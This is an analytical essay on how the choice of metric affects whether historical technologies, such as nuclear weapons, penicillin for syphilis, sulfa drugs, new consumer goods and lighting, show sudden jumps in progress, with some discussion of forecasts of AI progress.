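- One commenter agreed that incentives add more points to the curve, but didn't think this changed the odds of a jump just before AGI.
- Another thought the first few innovations in a technology are the abrupt ones, as with early aeroplanes compared with today's airliners. The question is then whether AI is already a mature technology.
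- The same commenter doubted that the incentives will differ much, since a great many people will be working for tiny improvements before AGI arrives too.
- Somebody else answered that simple discoveries with a large effect might still turn up late, because nothing guarantees that researchers explore the possibilities efficiently. Relativity was offered as a possible example from physics.
- There was also a complaint about the metric. Once programs get more than 90% right, the remaining errors are partly mistakes in the labels, and the interesting progress is happening elsewhere.

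Greenblatt's example is a single paper, and he says he wrote the post quickly, but it distinguishes two reasons a number may rise smoothly. The underlying ability may be rising smoothly, or people may be publishing as soon as they narrowly beat the last record. An analyst who suspects the second can measure how much worse the best current system performs without the discovery. By that measure, the effect of batch normalization would look much larger than 0.12 percentage points. Benchmarks can also overstate progress, since developers can inflate a score with work specific to the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses this problem as a game between developers and test designers.

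### Nuclear weapons on two metrics

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case in which the choice of metric changes the result. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports a jump of about 7,000 years, measuring explosives by the amount of TNT that would have the same effect as a given weight of the explosive. The jump is still over 3,000 years if one assumes linear progress or ignores the early gunpowder figure. These figures are slightly too low because AI Impacts counted the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the explosive material in the older ones.

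Progress stayed fast afterwards. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that in 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per unit of weight, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful.

Cost gives a very different picture. These are AI Impacts' estimates, in 2014 dollars, for as much explosive energy as a ton of TNT releases:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
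|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |

Each additional early bomb cost about $335 million and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, which works out to about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. On these figures, energy from a nuclear bomb cost about 1.6 times as much as the same energy from TNT, or more than ten times as much if the cost of the wartime programme is spread over the nine bombs that existed by 1946.

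The comparison is rough. The $25 million price (in 1940s dollars) comes from an anecdote about an admiral talking to a pilot before take-off. The conventional figures cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear ones cover much more of the weapon, so ordinary bombs probably cost more than the table shows. AI Impacts also had no long series of explosive prices, so it could not measure a discontinuity in cost. It found no clear gain, but this is a weaker result than finding a smooth trend.

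Costs apparently fell later. A 2013 American plan works out at about $400 per ton, although some of the weapons may have been refurbished.

Grace argues for measuring cost-effectiveness because somebody who wants to blow things up cheaply cares about energy per dollar and has no particular reason to care about weight. AI Impacts adds that some theories of why progress is continuous predict steady improvement in cost-effectiveness much more strongly than in explosive power per unit of weight. A defender of those theories can therefore accept the 7,000-year jump in power per unit of weight without conceding much.

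The argument for using weight, which Grace herself raises, is that bombs have to be delivered. One aeroplane can carry a nuclear weapon, while small bombs with the same total energy need many aeroplanes and crews, which seem to have cost much more than the bombs did. If each aircraft carried 5 tons, for example, delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would take 4,000 flights. The full cost of an attack might therefore have fallen abruptly even though the cost of the explosive did not. On the other hand, one huge explosion does less damage than the same energy spread over many small bombs, because it wastes much of its energy on what it has already destroyed.

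Grace lists still broader metrics: destruction per dollar, then the effect on the chance of winning the war, then the effect on the national interest. She generally expects progress to be smoother on metrics closer to what people really care about, but thinks nuclear weapons may be an exception. AI Impacts did not try to measure the broader metrics because even energy per dollar had been hard to measure.

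The flat cost may also reflect America's hurry to get nuclear weapons more than it reflects the technology. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace speculates that the weapons could have been much cheaper, but that the government kept paying to get them sooner until they were only about as cost-effective as ordinary bombs. Her account of falling costs, in which people take up each project when it first becomes worthwhile, doesn't fit this case well either. As she notes, most physicists did not think nuclear weapons were possible until a few years before they existed, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall.

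Grace traces the jump in power per weight mainly to physics. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so she argued that feeble nuclear weapons were not an option. A commenter disagreed, citing the Davy Crockett, a later American weapon only as powerful as about 10 tons of TNT. The reply was that Grace had meant power per unit of weight, on which the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons, so each was right about the metric they had in mind.

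I think the 7,000-year figure is a sound answer to a narrow question about bomb design. Whether destroying a city suddenly became cheaper is a separate question, and we can't tell from the existing cost figures because they leave out the cost of the aeroplanes.

### Picking the metric afterwards

Yudkowsky objects that people arguing for gradual progress can always find a smooth metric after the event. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could. Every part of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had precursors in earlier AI work, but he thinks a graph of how well programs played Go would still not be smooth.

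Astral Codex Ten gives a hypothetical example. Suppose an AI system's intelligence triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15 on something like an IQ scale, a minor journal reports progress on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. Historians might later identify the right scale and correctly conclude that progress had been steady throughout, but their conclusion would come too late to help anyone who lived through it.

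I think this objection is right about metrics that people discover afterwards. It is weaker against a metric that people were already tracking, because they could have extrapolated the trend and acted on it. Grace looks for smooth metrics because they make forecasting easier, and a metric can only do that if somebody chooses it in time.

The freedom to choose a metric also lets an analyst find a jump. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries from one shop to Grace's street, around the time her household discovered the shop had the cheapest seltzer. It excluded such metrics, along with ones nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. It also tried to avoid slight variations on a metric already known to jump. If explosive power per gram is discontinuous, explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb probably is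 too.

Less silly metrics can mislead in the same way if there are enough of them. Suppose a technology made no real jump, and an analyst checks it on 20 independent metrics. Each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, because of a missing record or a noisy trend. The chance that all 20 correctly show nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. So:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

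An analyst who reports only the most dramatic metric will therefore find a "discontinuity" in most technologies that never had one. With the eight metrics on the cotton gin list, the chance of a false discontinuity would be 34%. Real metrics overlap, which usually lowers these figures. If all 20 always moved together, they would amount to one metric, and the chance would be 5% again.

The false-alarm rate may be higher than five per cent. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, 22 had no robust discontinuity, but four of those 22 (18%) had one that the researchers considered doubtful. At that rate, 20 independent metrics would give at least one false alarm about 98% of the time. This estimate is rough, because a doubtful discontinuity may be real and the researchers favoured subjects prone to sudden jumps.

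Someone who wants a smooth result can also probably find one by trying enough metrics. If each of 20 independent metrics has a 10% chance of not showing a real jump, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them won't show it.

### Deciding in advance

The remedy is to choose the metrics before seeing the results. To test the claim that Whitney's gin was a large discontinuity, the analyst starts, before looking up any output figures, by writing down the gin's purpose, which is to turn raw cotton into saleable fibre as cheaply as possible. The main metric is therefore the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton. Old prices are hard to find, so the analyst names cotton per worker per day as a substitute, and notes that it will overstate the benefit of machines that are expensive or run on animal power. The analyst also lists injuries as a separate metric.

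The analyst also writes down that a jump of less than 100 years would count against the claim, as would evidence that many growers kept their old gins for decades. AI Impacts found a jump of 10 to 25 years and foot gins still in use sixty years later, and both findings count against the claim. The analyst can still say that the gin was probably a moderate discontinuity in output per worker, but shouldn't search for a ninth metric on which it was a large one.

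Every metric on the list goes into the report, including those that showed nothing and those the analyst dropped for lack of data. Readers can then judge whether one dramatic result came from two attempts or twenty. If an analyst needs to search through 20 metrics, a stricter test for each one, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.25%, keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%.

AI Impacts usually chose its metrics while looking for data rather than beforehand, and often dropped one partway through. It published a list of the suggestions it left out. This approach suited its aim of learning roughly how easy large discontinuities are to find, but it is much less suitable for judging a single technology.

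An analyst studying a famous invention already knows roughly what happened, so writing the metrics down first only partly protects against bias. Analysts can reduce the bias further by choosing metrics that people were recording or competing over before the invention, or by letting a colleague who doesn't know the history choose. Bias is easier to avoid with a technology that doesn't exist yet, because analysts can publish their metrics before anyone knows the result.

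## Measure a new drug by cures, deaths and treatment time

When a new drug replaces an old one, an analyst can measure how many patients it cures, how long the treatment takes, or how many people still catch the disease and die of it. These metrics give different results for penicillin as a treatment for syphilis. Syphilis is a sexually transmitted bacterial infection that begins with a sore and often a rash. It can then cause no symptoms for many years before it damages the heart or the brain.

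### Syphilis treatment before penicillin

Doctors treated syphilis with mercury for more than 400 years. Ayres (1902), in *The Treatment of Syphilis*, saw no hope of a cure unless the patient took the full dose constantly for about three years. Mercury could cause kidney failure and make teeth fall out, and it killed many patients. It also may not have helped much. In a 1943 review reprinted in the Office of War Information's *Syphilis* (1945), the American specialists Stokes, Beerman and Wammock judged that the milder and more popular mercury treatments had done little to change the course of the disease.

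Salvarsan was a great improvement. Wilhelm Wechselmann, who tried it on 80 patients in Berlin, reported in 1910 that no earlier drug came close to its speed and thoroughness, according to the James Lind Library's *Paul Ehrlich and studies of the effects of dyes on infectious organisms*. Ehrlich, who developed the drug, had hoped that one dose would be enough. (His Nobel Prize, which Grace and AI Impacts both credit to Salvarsan, dates from 1908, two years before the drug came into use.)

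Patients relapsed after one dose, so doctors gave more injections and added bismuth, a heavy metal. *Cooperative Clinical Studies of the Treatment of Syphilis in the United States* recommended 20 to 30 injections of an arsenic drug together with bismuth, then another year of heavy metal after every sign of the disease had gone. Parascandola's *John Mahoney and the Introduction of Penicillin to Treat Syphilis* explains that a patient might have to see a doctor every week for a year or more, and many gave up.

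Mahoney ran a government laboratory for venereal disease on Staten Island. He obtained penicillin for research on gonorrhoea and used a little of it on syphilis. Penicillin had no effect on the bacteria in a test tube, but it worked in rabbits. In June 1943 his team began treating four syphilis patients, who received six injections a day for eight days. Time magazine reported that the team re-examined all four six years later and pronounced them cured, although doctors usually preferred to wait ten years before declaring a cure.

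### Cures among patients who finished

The cure rate among completers counts only patients who finished the treatment. For this metric AI Impacts relies on a 1962 review by R. R. Willcox. He cites several large studies in which arsenic and bismuth cured over 90% of patients who completed the course. With early penicillin treatment, 85% of patients had a negative blood test after 11 months. On these figures penicillin was no better than the treatment it replaced, so there was no jump in this metric.

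Stokes, Beerman and Wammock estimated that about 40% of patients recover without any treatment. Suppose mercury added nothing to that, so the cure rate was 40% in 1910, and that it had reached 90% by 1943. It would then have risen 50 percentage points in 33 years, or about 1.5 points a year. A perfect drug could have added only 10 more points, less than seven years of progress at that rate. On this metric, no drug introduced in 1943 could have reached the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

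The earlier trend was this steep because mercury had been such a poor treatment that Salvarsan produced a huge gain.

Other metrics were also improving quickly before penicillin. Josef Jadassohn, who chaired a League of Nations commission on syphilis, surveyed several countries on the effect of Salvarsan and related drugs. According to the replies, these drugs reduced new cases by 75 to 80% in Belgium, Sweden and Holland, but by only 25% in Norway. These estimates are rough, but the highest are about as large as the later fall in American cases commonly credited to penicillin.

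### Cures among everyone offered treatment

Willcox also cites a 1948 paper which found that perhaps only a quarter of patients received the minimum curative dose of arsenic and bismuth. The side effects could be serious, and their reputation deterred other patients. Nearly everyone could complete a course of penicillin.

The cure rate among those offered treatment includes the people who dropped out:

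arsenic and bismuth: 0.25 × 0.90 ≈ 23%

penicillin: nearly 1 × 0.85 = up to 85%

On this metric penicillin was almost four times as good. The US Public Health Service's *VD Fact Sheet* of April 1948 gives similar completion rates. It reports that 30% of early syphilis patients in ordinary clinics had received the minimum course of arsenic and heavy metal, while 99% of hospital patients on penicillin completed their treatment.

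Grace made a conditional estimate of how many years of progress this gain was worth. She supposed that penicillin treated four times as many patients as the drugs just before it, that both treatments cured most of the people who took them, and that many of these people would otherwise have died. She also supposed that the cure rate among those offered treatment had barely improved in the roughly thirty years between Salvarsan and penicillin. In that case, penicillin would be worth at least thirty years of progress, and perhaps much more, because it would have nearly quadrupled the cure rate, a larger improvement than in all those years.

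Grace had no data to check this, and the supposition that there had been little progress since Salvarsan looks doubtful. Doctors had added bismuth and learned that continuous treatment worked much better than treatment with breaks. By the early 1940s some hospitals were also giving arsenic in intensive courses lasting only days or weeks. Stokes and colleagues listed fewer dropouts among the possible advantages of a quick course. So the completion rate may have been rising before penicillin arrived, at least in those hospitals, but no series of rates from 1910 to 1943 is available to measure any rise.

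The figure of 23% is also too low if the analyst wants to know how many patients recovered, because it assumes that an unfinished course cures nobody. Stokes and colleagues estimated that "a little treatment" raises the recovery rate from 40% to between 60 and 70%. If that applies to the three quarters who dropped out, the older treatment's rate becomes:

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × (0.60 to 0.70) ≈ 68 to 75%

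Most of penicillin's fourfold advantage then disappears. These recovery figures are rough and include patients who merely escaped serious illness. Patients who stopped treatment early could also still infect others. Among patients given arsenic without heavy metal, 64% of those who had one to four injections had an infectious relapse, compared with 14% of those who had five to nine.

These numbers may help explain why so many people abandoned treatment, which puzzled Grace because she had found death rates for untreated syphilis of between 8% and 58%. The sores healed soon after treatment began, many patients would never become seriously ill, and the injections were unpleasant and occasionally fatal, so dropping out may have seemed more reasonable to a patient than it does from the death rates alone.

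The completion rate depends on the setting as well as the drug. The 99% in the fact sheet comes from patients who were staying in hospital for 4 to 14 days. *Risk factors for treatment non completion among patients with syphilis* found that only 89 of 171 patients (52%) at an urban hospital completed their treatment in 2018. An analyst who compared penicillin's 2018 rate with arsenic's 1940s rate would greatly understate penicillin's advantage.

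### What counts as a cure

None of the cure rates above is quite comparable with the others, because doctors defined success differently and checked for it at different times.

| Treatment | Definition of success | Time of check | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic and bismuth, patients who completed the course | "Cure", as several large studies reported it | Varied | over 90% |
| Older treatments at Johns Hopkins Hospital | Cure on complete re-examination | 5 years or more | 82% if treatment began at the earliest stage, 69% at the secondary stage |
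| Penicillin in the US, before May 1944 | Negative blood test | 11 months | 85% |
| Penicillin in the US, after May 1944 | Negative blood test | 11 months | 60% |
| Penicillin for secondary syphilis, sometimes with arsenic | Negative blood test | 12 to 15 months | 57 to 68% |
| One injection of long-acting penicillin, 2025 trial | Negative blood test, or a large fall in antibodies | 6 months | 76% |

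The Johns Hopkins results give reason to doubt the "over 90%" figure. The rates were lower partly because the 551 patients had received varying amounts of treatment, but the doctors also checked for years to see whether the disease returned. Results differed by 13 percentage points depending on the stage at which treatment began, so the results of two studies with different mixtures of patients could easily differ by more than the gap between arsenic and penicillin.

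The fall from 85% to 60% after May 1944 also complicates the comparison. Willcox reports both figures, and AI Impacts uses the higher one. With the lower one, penicillin's cure rate among those offered treatment would be about 60%, which is still well above 23% but less than three times as high.

A positive blood test also doesn't prove that the drug has failed. The 2025 trial randomly assigned 249 people to one or three injections. It counted treatment as successful if the test became negative or antibodies fell at least fourfold, which is two dilutions (HealthDay, *One Dose of Benzathine Penicillin G Noninferior to Three Doses for Syphilis*, 2025). By that definition, three injections succeeded in 70% of patients and one injection in 76%, according to the American Sexual Health Association's *One Dose of Penicillin Found Effective for Syphilis*. The difference was not statistically significant.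 Researchers still describe this form of penicillin as highly effective, but an analyst who compared its 76% with the old 90% would conclude that treatment had got worse since the 1930s.

Better evidence from the 1940s is unlikely to turn up. *Treatment of syphilis, 1989*, a review of the literature, notes that researchers did the early penicillin studies before modern methods for clinical trials existed and did not repeat them when the recommended doses changed. AI Impacts says it did not check whether its two cure rates use the same definition, or how reliable Willcox's review is. The finding of no jump among patients who completed treatment is therefore tentative, though a large jump is unlikely because there was little room for improvement.

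### Treatment time

Treatment time appears to have fallen dramatically, from about a year with arsenic and bismuth to eight days for the first penicillin patients. Ayres's three years of mercury provides an earlier point for the trend. If we date the one-year course to 1935, when the League of Nations commission published its recommendations, treatment time had fallen by two thirds in 33 years, or halved about every 21 years. Going from a year to eight days takes about 5.5 halvings, or about 115 years of progress at that rate. Eight years had passed since 1935, so the jump is about 107 years, which would be a large discontinuity.

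This result depends heavily on the assumed trend. With only two earlier points, an analyst could just as well assume that treatment had been getting shorter by a fixed number of days each year, which would make the jump only about 8 years.

More importantly, the calculation leaves out the intensive arsenic courses. In the fastest, a patient spent five days in hospital while an arsenic drug dripped into a vein for 8 to 12 hours a day. Stokes and colleagues considered the results about as good as those of the slow method. Doctors were using the five-day course before Mahoney treated anyone with penicillin, so the eight-day penicillin course was not the fastest treatment.

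Faster treatment carried a higher risk of death. Stokes and colleagues estimated the risk at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300 for the five-day drip, about 1 in 1,500 for courses of 10 to 12 weeks, and about 1 in 1,950 for the standard slow course. They thought wartime urgency was the main justification for the intensive methods.

An analyst can deal with this by measuring the shortest course that keeps the risk of death below, say, 1 in 1,000. That excludes the drip, since any arsenic course of 20 days or less carried a higher risk. The earlier record then falls from three years in 1902 to about 12 weeks in 1943, halving about every 11 years. At that rate, going from 12 weeks to eight days would take about 38 years. This metric is closer to what patients wanted, and under it penicillin gets credit for making quick treatment safe, since arsenic had already made treatment quick. But the analyst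 has to choose the risk limit, and should do so before calculating the jump.

AI Impacts did not calculate a separate jump for treatment time. It considered time as part of the full cost to the patient, which would also require putting a price on avoided suffering. It guessed that penicillin was not a large discontinuity in this cost, because Salvarsan had also been a huge improvement on mercury. Grace had earlier guessed that penicillin might be worth a few decades of progress in reducing costs, but probably not much more.

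Treatment has become shorter since then. The NIH's *One dose of antibiotic treats early syphilis as well as three doses* (2025) describes the 2025 trial, which suggests that patients with early syphilis need only one visit for an injection.

### Cases and deaths in the United States

AI Impacts found no substantial discontinuity in national statistics on syphilis in the United States, although cases fell by about 80% in fifteen years. The largest jump, in 1944, equalled four years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts had only about three years of data for calculating that rate, because the case numbers it could find began in 1941, and early supplies of penicillin may already have affected the last of those years.

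The number of cases is also a poor guide to how many people were catching syphilis, because it includes people whom doctors diagnosed years after infection. In US Public Health Service figures, total reported cases among civilians fell from 3.6 to 2.6 per 1,000 people between the fiscal years 1944 and 1947, mostly because doctors found fewer late cases. Primary and secondary cases, which are recent infections, rose from 0.62 to 0.76 per 1,000. An analyst who used the total would therefore see progress while new infections seem to have been increasing.

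Wartime testing may be part of the reason. The government tested the blood of millions of men for the draft, which must have uncovered many old infections. Reported cases rise and fall with the amount of testing, even if the disease does not change.

The record of deaths is much longer. The largest departure from the trend that AI Impacts found between 1916 and 2015 was a drop in deaths in about 1940, equal to five years of progress. Penicillin can't have caused it, because in June 1942 there was still only enough American penicillin to treat ten patients.

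The Public Health Service figures show a smooth decline. The death rate fell from 15.0 per 100,000 people in 1939 to 12.1 in 1943, or about 0.7 a year. By 1945, after the army had adopted penicillin, it was 10.7, so it was still falling by about 0.7 a year. It dropped below 10 in 1946. Infant deaths from syphilis had almost halved before penicillin, from 0.79 per 1,000 births in 1933 to 0.41 in 1941.

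AI Impacts found it strange that the decline began so early. Apart from the disease perhaps becoming milder, the only possible cause it identified was a national campaign against syphilis that Surgeon General Thomas Parran launched in 1938, with public education, blood tests and a network of clinics. Arsenic injections given in the 1920s may also have prevented some deaths in 1940, because syphilis often kills people decades after they catch it.

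### How a better drug changes the death rate

A simple formula links what a drug does for a patient to what happens in national statistics:

deaths = cases × (share treated × fatality if treated + share untreated × fatality if untreated)

"Fatality" is the share of those patients who die, including any killed by the treatment. A new drug directly changes only the fatality if treated. Deaths will fall suddenly only if the share treated also rises quickly and the number of cases doesn't rise enough to cancel out the benefit.

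In an invented example, a disease infects 1,000 people a year and kills 20% of them. Deaths have been falling by 6 a year and now stand at 200. A new drug then cuts the death rate to 2% among patients who take it, but it reaches only another 10% of patients each year. For simplicity, nothing else changes.

| Years since the drug arrived | Share treated | Deaths that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 200 |
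| 1 | 10% | 182 |
| 2 | 20% | 164 |
| 5 | 50% | 110 |
| 10 | 100% | 20 |

Deaths fall by 18 a year. In the first year, that equals three years of progress at the old rate, or a jump of 2 years after subtracting the year that passed. If every patient had taken the drug at once, deaths would have fallen by 180, which equals 30 years of progress, or a jump of 29 years. The drug is equally good in both cases, but slow uptake produces a steady decline instead of a substantial discontinuity.

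Uptake of penicillin was slow at first because the drug was scarce. The organisers of the first large syphilis trial, in the autumn of 1943, expected to have enough for 350 patients a month, according to Parascandola. That is 4,200 a year, enough to treat only about 5% of the roughly 78,000 primary and secondary cases that doctors were reporting among civilians each year. The army made penicillin its routine treatment for syphilis in June 1944, after supplies had increased.

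The long delay between infection and death smooths the decline even further. Suppose everyone who catches the disease in the example takes the new drug from the first day, but the drug comes too late for those infected earlier. If deaths are spread evenly over the 20 years after infection, the yearly total falls by only 9 a year for 20 years. Each year's fall equals one and a half years of progress at the earlier rate, or a jump of six months. For a slow disease like syphilis, the formula works only if the analyst follows everyone infected in a given year and counts their deaths whenever they occur, because annual death statistics mix patients from several decades of treatment.

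A drug can also change the number of cases. Penicillin quickly made patients non-infectious, which should have reduced the number of people they infected. But some public health officials worried that an easy cure would make people less careful and increase venereal disease. The rise in early cases up to 1947 is consistent with that worry, but more testing or soldiers bringing infections home could also explain it.

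### Why sulfa drugs produced a visible break

Sulfa drugs came into use in the United States a few years before penicillin, and their effect on national death rates is much easier to see. Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010), in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, estimated that between 1937 and 1943 the drugs reduced deaths by these amounts:

| Cause of death | Reduction due to sulfa drugs |
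|---|---|
| Pregnancy and childbirth | 24 to 36% |
| Pneumonia | 17 to 32% |
| Scarlet fever | 52 to 65% |

They looked for a change in a disease's own trend when the drugs arrived in 1937. They also compared diseases that sulfa drugs could treat with infectious diseases that they could not, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that deaths from a treatable disease fell by 40% and deaths from an untreatable one fell by 15%. The 15% fall is roughly what better food, housing and nursing would have achieved without the drug, so the analyst credits the drug with only the additional fall.

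That reasoning assumes that death rates from the two kinds of disease would have followed similar trends without the drugs. If something else, such as safer deliveries, had begun to reduce deaths from pneumonia or childbirth in about 1937, the method would wrongly count that reduction as an effect of sulfa drugs. Similar trend breaks in several diseases make such a coincidence less likely.

The main change in the formula was in the fatality if treated. Sulfa drugs were the first effective treatment for several of these diseases, so before 1937 a patient who saw a doctor was not much more likely to survive than one who didn't. Syphilis patients, by contrast, already had arsenic. The infections that sulfa drugs treated also kill within days or weeks, so saving a patient in 1938 reduced the deaths recorded for that year.

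The share of patients treated must have risen quickly too. In the Birmingham trial, a sulfa drug reduced deaths among pneumonia patients by about 70%. If it worked equally well everywhere, a national fall of 17 to 32% means that the drugs reached between a quarter and a half of the patients who would have died of pneumonia without them. The real share was probably higher, because sulfa drugs don't treat every cause of pneumonia. Jayachandran and colleagues also found that white Americans benefited more than black Americans, which suggests that access to treatment limited the effect. Deaths could have fallen this much without any change in the number of cases.

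A visible break in a trend can be smaller than a ten-year discontinuity. The reductions in the table built up over six years. Suppose maternal deaths had been falling by 2% a year, and sulfa drugs then removed a further 30% at a steady pace between 1937 and 1943. Each year would bring roughly four years of progress at the old rate, which is a jump of three years. By 1943, the death rate would be almost 18 years ahead of the old trend. An analyst would find a substantial discontinuity by comparing 1937 directly with 1943, but not by checking one year at a time. The actual size of the discontinuity depends on the earlier trend for each disease.

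The effect is also smaller on broader metrics. Jayachandran and colleagues estimated that sulfa drugs reduced deaths from all causes by 2 to 3% and added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy. Grace didn't check this metric for syphilis, because the disease was never common enough for its disappearance in one year to visibly change life expectancy.

The results for both drugs are as follows:

| Metric | Verdict | What the verdict means |
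|---|---|---|
| Syphilis cure rate among completers | Probably no jump: over 90% before penicillin, 60 to 85% with early penicillin | Arsenic and bismuth already worked for patients who could endure them, which left little room for improvement |
| Syphilis cure rate among those offered treatment | A large gain, from about 23% to as much as 85%; Grace's thirty years or more depends on untested assumptions | Far more patients finished the treatment; the gain is much smaller if unfinished courses also cured people |
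| Length of syphilis treatment | From no jump to about 107 years | Penicillin made short treatment safe, but five-day arsenic courses already existed |
| US syphilis cases | No substantial discontinuity; the largest jump was 4 years, in 1944 | The earlier trend is only about three years long, and the total includes many old infections |
| US syphilis deaths | No substantial discontinuity; the largest jump was 5 years, in about 1940 | Uptake took time and deaths came long after infection, so a sudden improvement in treatment could not appear as a sudden fall |
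| US deaths from childbirth, pneumonia and scarlet fever after 1937 | A clear break in the trend, of unknown size in years | Sulfa drugs spread quickly and were often the first effective treatment for infections that kill fast |

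## Measure cost when the product could not be bought before

A drug that cures no more patients than its predecessor may still be a great advance if it is much cheaper. But cost is hard to use as a metric for a discovery, because nobody could buy the product beforehand, as with penicillin, which had no price in 1935.

Economists call this the new goods problem. A price index compares what the same goods cost at two dates, and a new good has a price at only one of them. Alfred Marshall wrote in 1887 that the difficulty was "insuperable" when comparing two distant periods without detailed statistics for the years between (quoted in Diewert 2021). He thought people could deal with it fairly well if they had regular statistics.

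A new product has no earlier price to compare with, so statistical agencies often "link" it into a price index. They add the product when it appears and assume that its price, adjusted for quality, has changed by exactly as much as the prices of similar goods. *Are Medical Prices Declining?* (Cutler, McClellan and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of a small pump that helps a failing heart. Hospitals had no such pump in 1987, and by 1994 it made up almost 1% of the average heart attack patient's bill. Linking the pump into the index does not account for any lives it saves. An analyst looking for a discovery in such an index could miss it completely.

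### The price at which nobody would buy

In 1940, the British economist John Hicks suggested filling in the missing price with the lowest price at which demand would have been zero, known as the reservation price. This works because a product that doesn't exist affects buyers in the same way as one too expensive for anyone to buy.

Suppose people would buy 100 − 2P doses of a new drug each year at a price of P dollars per dose, and the drug goes on sale at $10.

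reservation price: 100 − 2P = 0, so P = $50

doses sold at $10: 100 − 2 × 10 = 80

consumer surplus: ½ × (50 − 10) × 80 = $1,600

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay. The most eager buyer would have paid almost $50 and the least eager only $10, so buyers gain an average of $20 per dose on 80 doses. In the price index, the launch counts as a price drop from $50 to $10, or 80%.

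This supplies the missing price, but the analyst still has no earlier trend to compare the fall against. The analyst could estimate reservation prices for earlier years too, but they would change with people's incomes and the alternatives on sale, and would not show how fast anyone was making progress towards the drug. To express the 80% fall in years of progress, the analyst needs a broader metric, such as the cost of treating the same disease with older drugs.

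*Experimental Economics and the New Goods Problem* (Diewert, Fox and Schreyer, 2019) points out that Hicks's method also assumes people had preferences about the product before it existed. That seems reasonable for a cure, since patients in 1900 wanted to survive, but it is less clear what anyone in 1900 would have paid for a laser.

### What a new breakfast cereal was worth

Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, applied the method to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989. He used 137 weeks of supermarket sales from seven American metropolitan areas to estimate how each cereal's sales responded to its own price and to its rivals' prices.

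The cereal sold for $3.48 a pound, and he estimated that demand would have fallen to zero at $7.14. The consumer surplus came to $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents per American. He reduced this to $66.8 million because the new brand probably let General Mills charge more for its other Cheerios. He calculated that if other new cereals were worth as much to buyers, leaving them out for ten years had made the official price index for cereal 20 to 25% too high.

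The estimated reservation price of $7.14 has a standard error of $1.33. No shop in the data charged close to that much, so Hausman had to extend the demand curve well beyond the observed prices, and the result depends on the shape he assumed. He also tried a common curve in which a 1% price rise always reduces sales by the same percentage. Sales on such a curve never reach zero, so the reservation price is infinite, and the surplus was about three times as large. He rejected this version because it treats all cereals as equally close substitutes. For a cautious estimate, he extended the curve as a straight line from the actual price, which gave a reservation price between $5.55 and $5.94.

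In a published comment on Hausman's chapter, Timothy Bresnahan doubted that one more kind of Cheerios could be worth so much. To separate the effect of price on sales from the effect of sales on price, Hausman had assumed that nothing shifted demand for a brand in several cities at once. A national advertising campaign would violate that assumption. It could raise prices and sales together, so buyers would seem less sensitive to price than they were, and the estimated surplus would be too large.

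The shape of the curve matters even more for the imaginary drug. At $10, a 1% price rise reduces sales by 0.25%. If a 1% rise reduced sales by 0.25% at every price, the surplus would be infinite instead of $1,600. Both curves fit the launch price, the launch sales and the response to a small price change equally well. Demand for a life-saving drug may well be this insensitive to price, so the problem could be worse for medical discoveries than for cereal.

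In *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, Diewert and Feenstra (2022) compared two kinds of demand curve using one grocery store's frozen juice sales. The estimated gain to shoppers from two new juices was 0.83% with a curve that assumes a constant percentage response to price, and 0.13% with a more flexible curve. The flexible curve also made shoppers look about three times as sensitive to price, which would produce roughly half of this sixfold gap, in proportional terms, even if both curves had the same shape. Diewert and Feenstra describe the treatment of new goods as an unresolved issue for statistical agencies.

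The choice doesn't always matter this much. *Reassessing the Welfare Gains from Changes in Product Variety* (Melser, 2025) used data on ten types of product in New York supermarkets from 2006 to 2020. Some newer demand curves with finite reservation prices gave broadly similar results to the constant-percentage curve. But the usual shortcut formula generally gave larger gains than a full estimate of shoppers' preferences. One difficulty is that the shortcut relies on a product's share of spending when it first appears or is about to disappear, and these shares tend to be unusual.

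Few discoveries have data this good. For penicillin, for example, nobody has several years of weekly sales from seven cities with enough price variation to estimate a demand curve.

### Price the service instead

Another solution is to price what the product does instead of the product itself. People could buy an hour of light in 1800, before electric bulbs were sold.

Nordhaus, in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, chose lighting because the service has stayed much the same while the devices have changed completely. He measured it in lumen-hours, where a lumen is a unit of visible light. Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists his figures for how much light each device gives for the energy it uses:

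| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Open fire | 0.002 |
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Candle made from whale wax | 0.10 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

This single series continues through several discoveries, so it has an earlier rate of progress. AIER, an American economic research institute, quotes Nordhaus's estimates that efficiency improved by 0.04% a year up to the candles of the early nineteenth century, and by 3.5% a year from 1800 to 1992. The gas lamp's advantage over the candle equals more than 2,000 years of progress at the old rate, but about 26 years at the new one.

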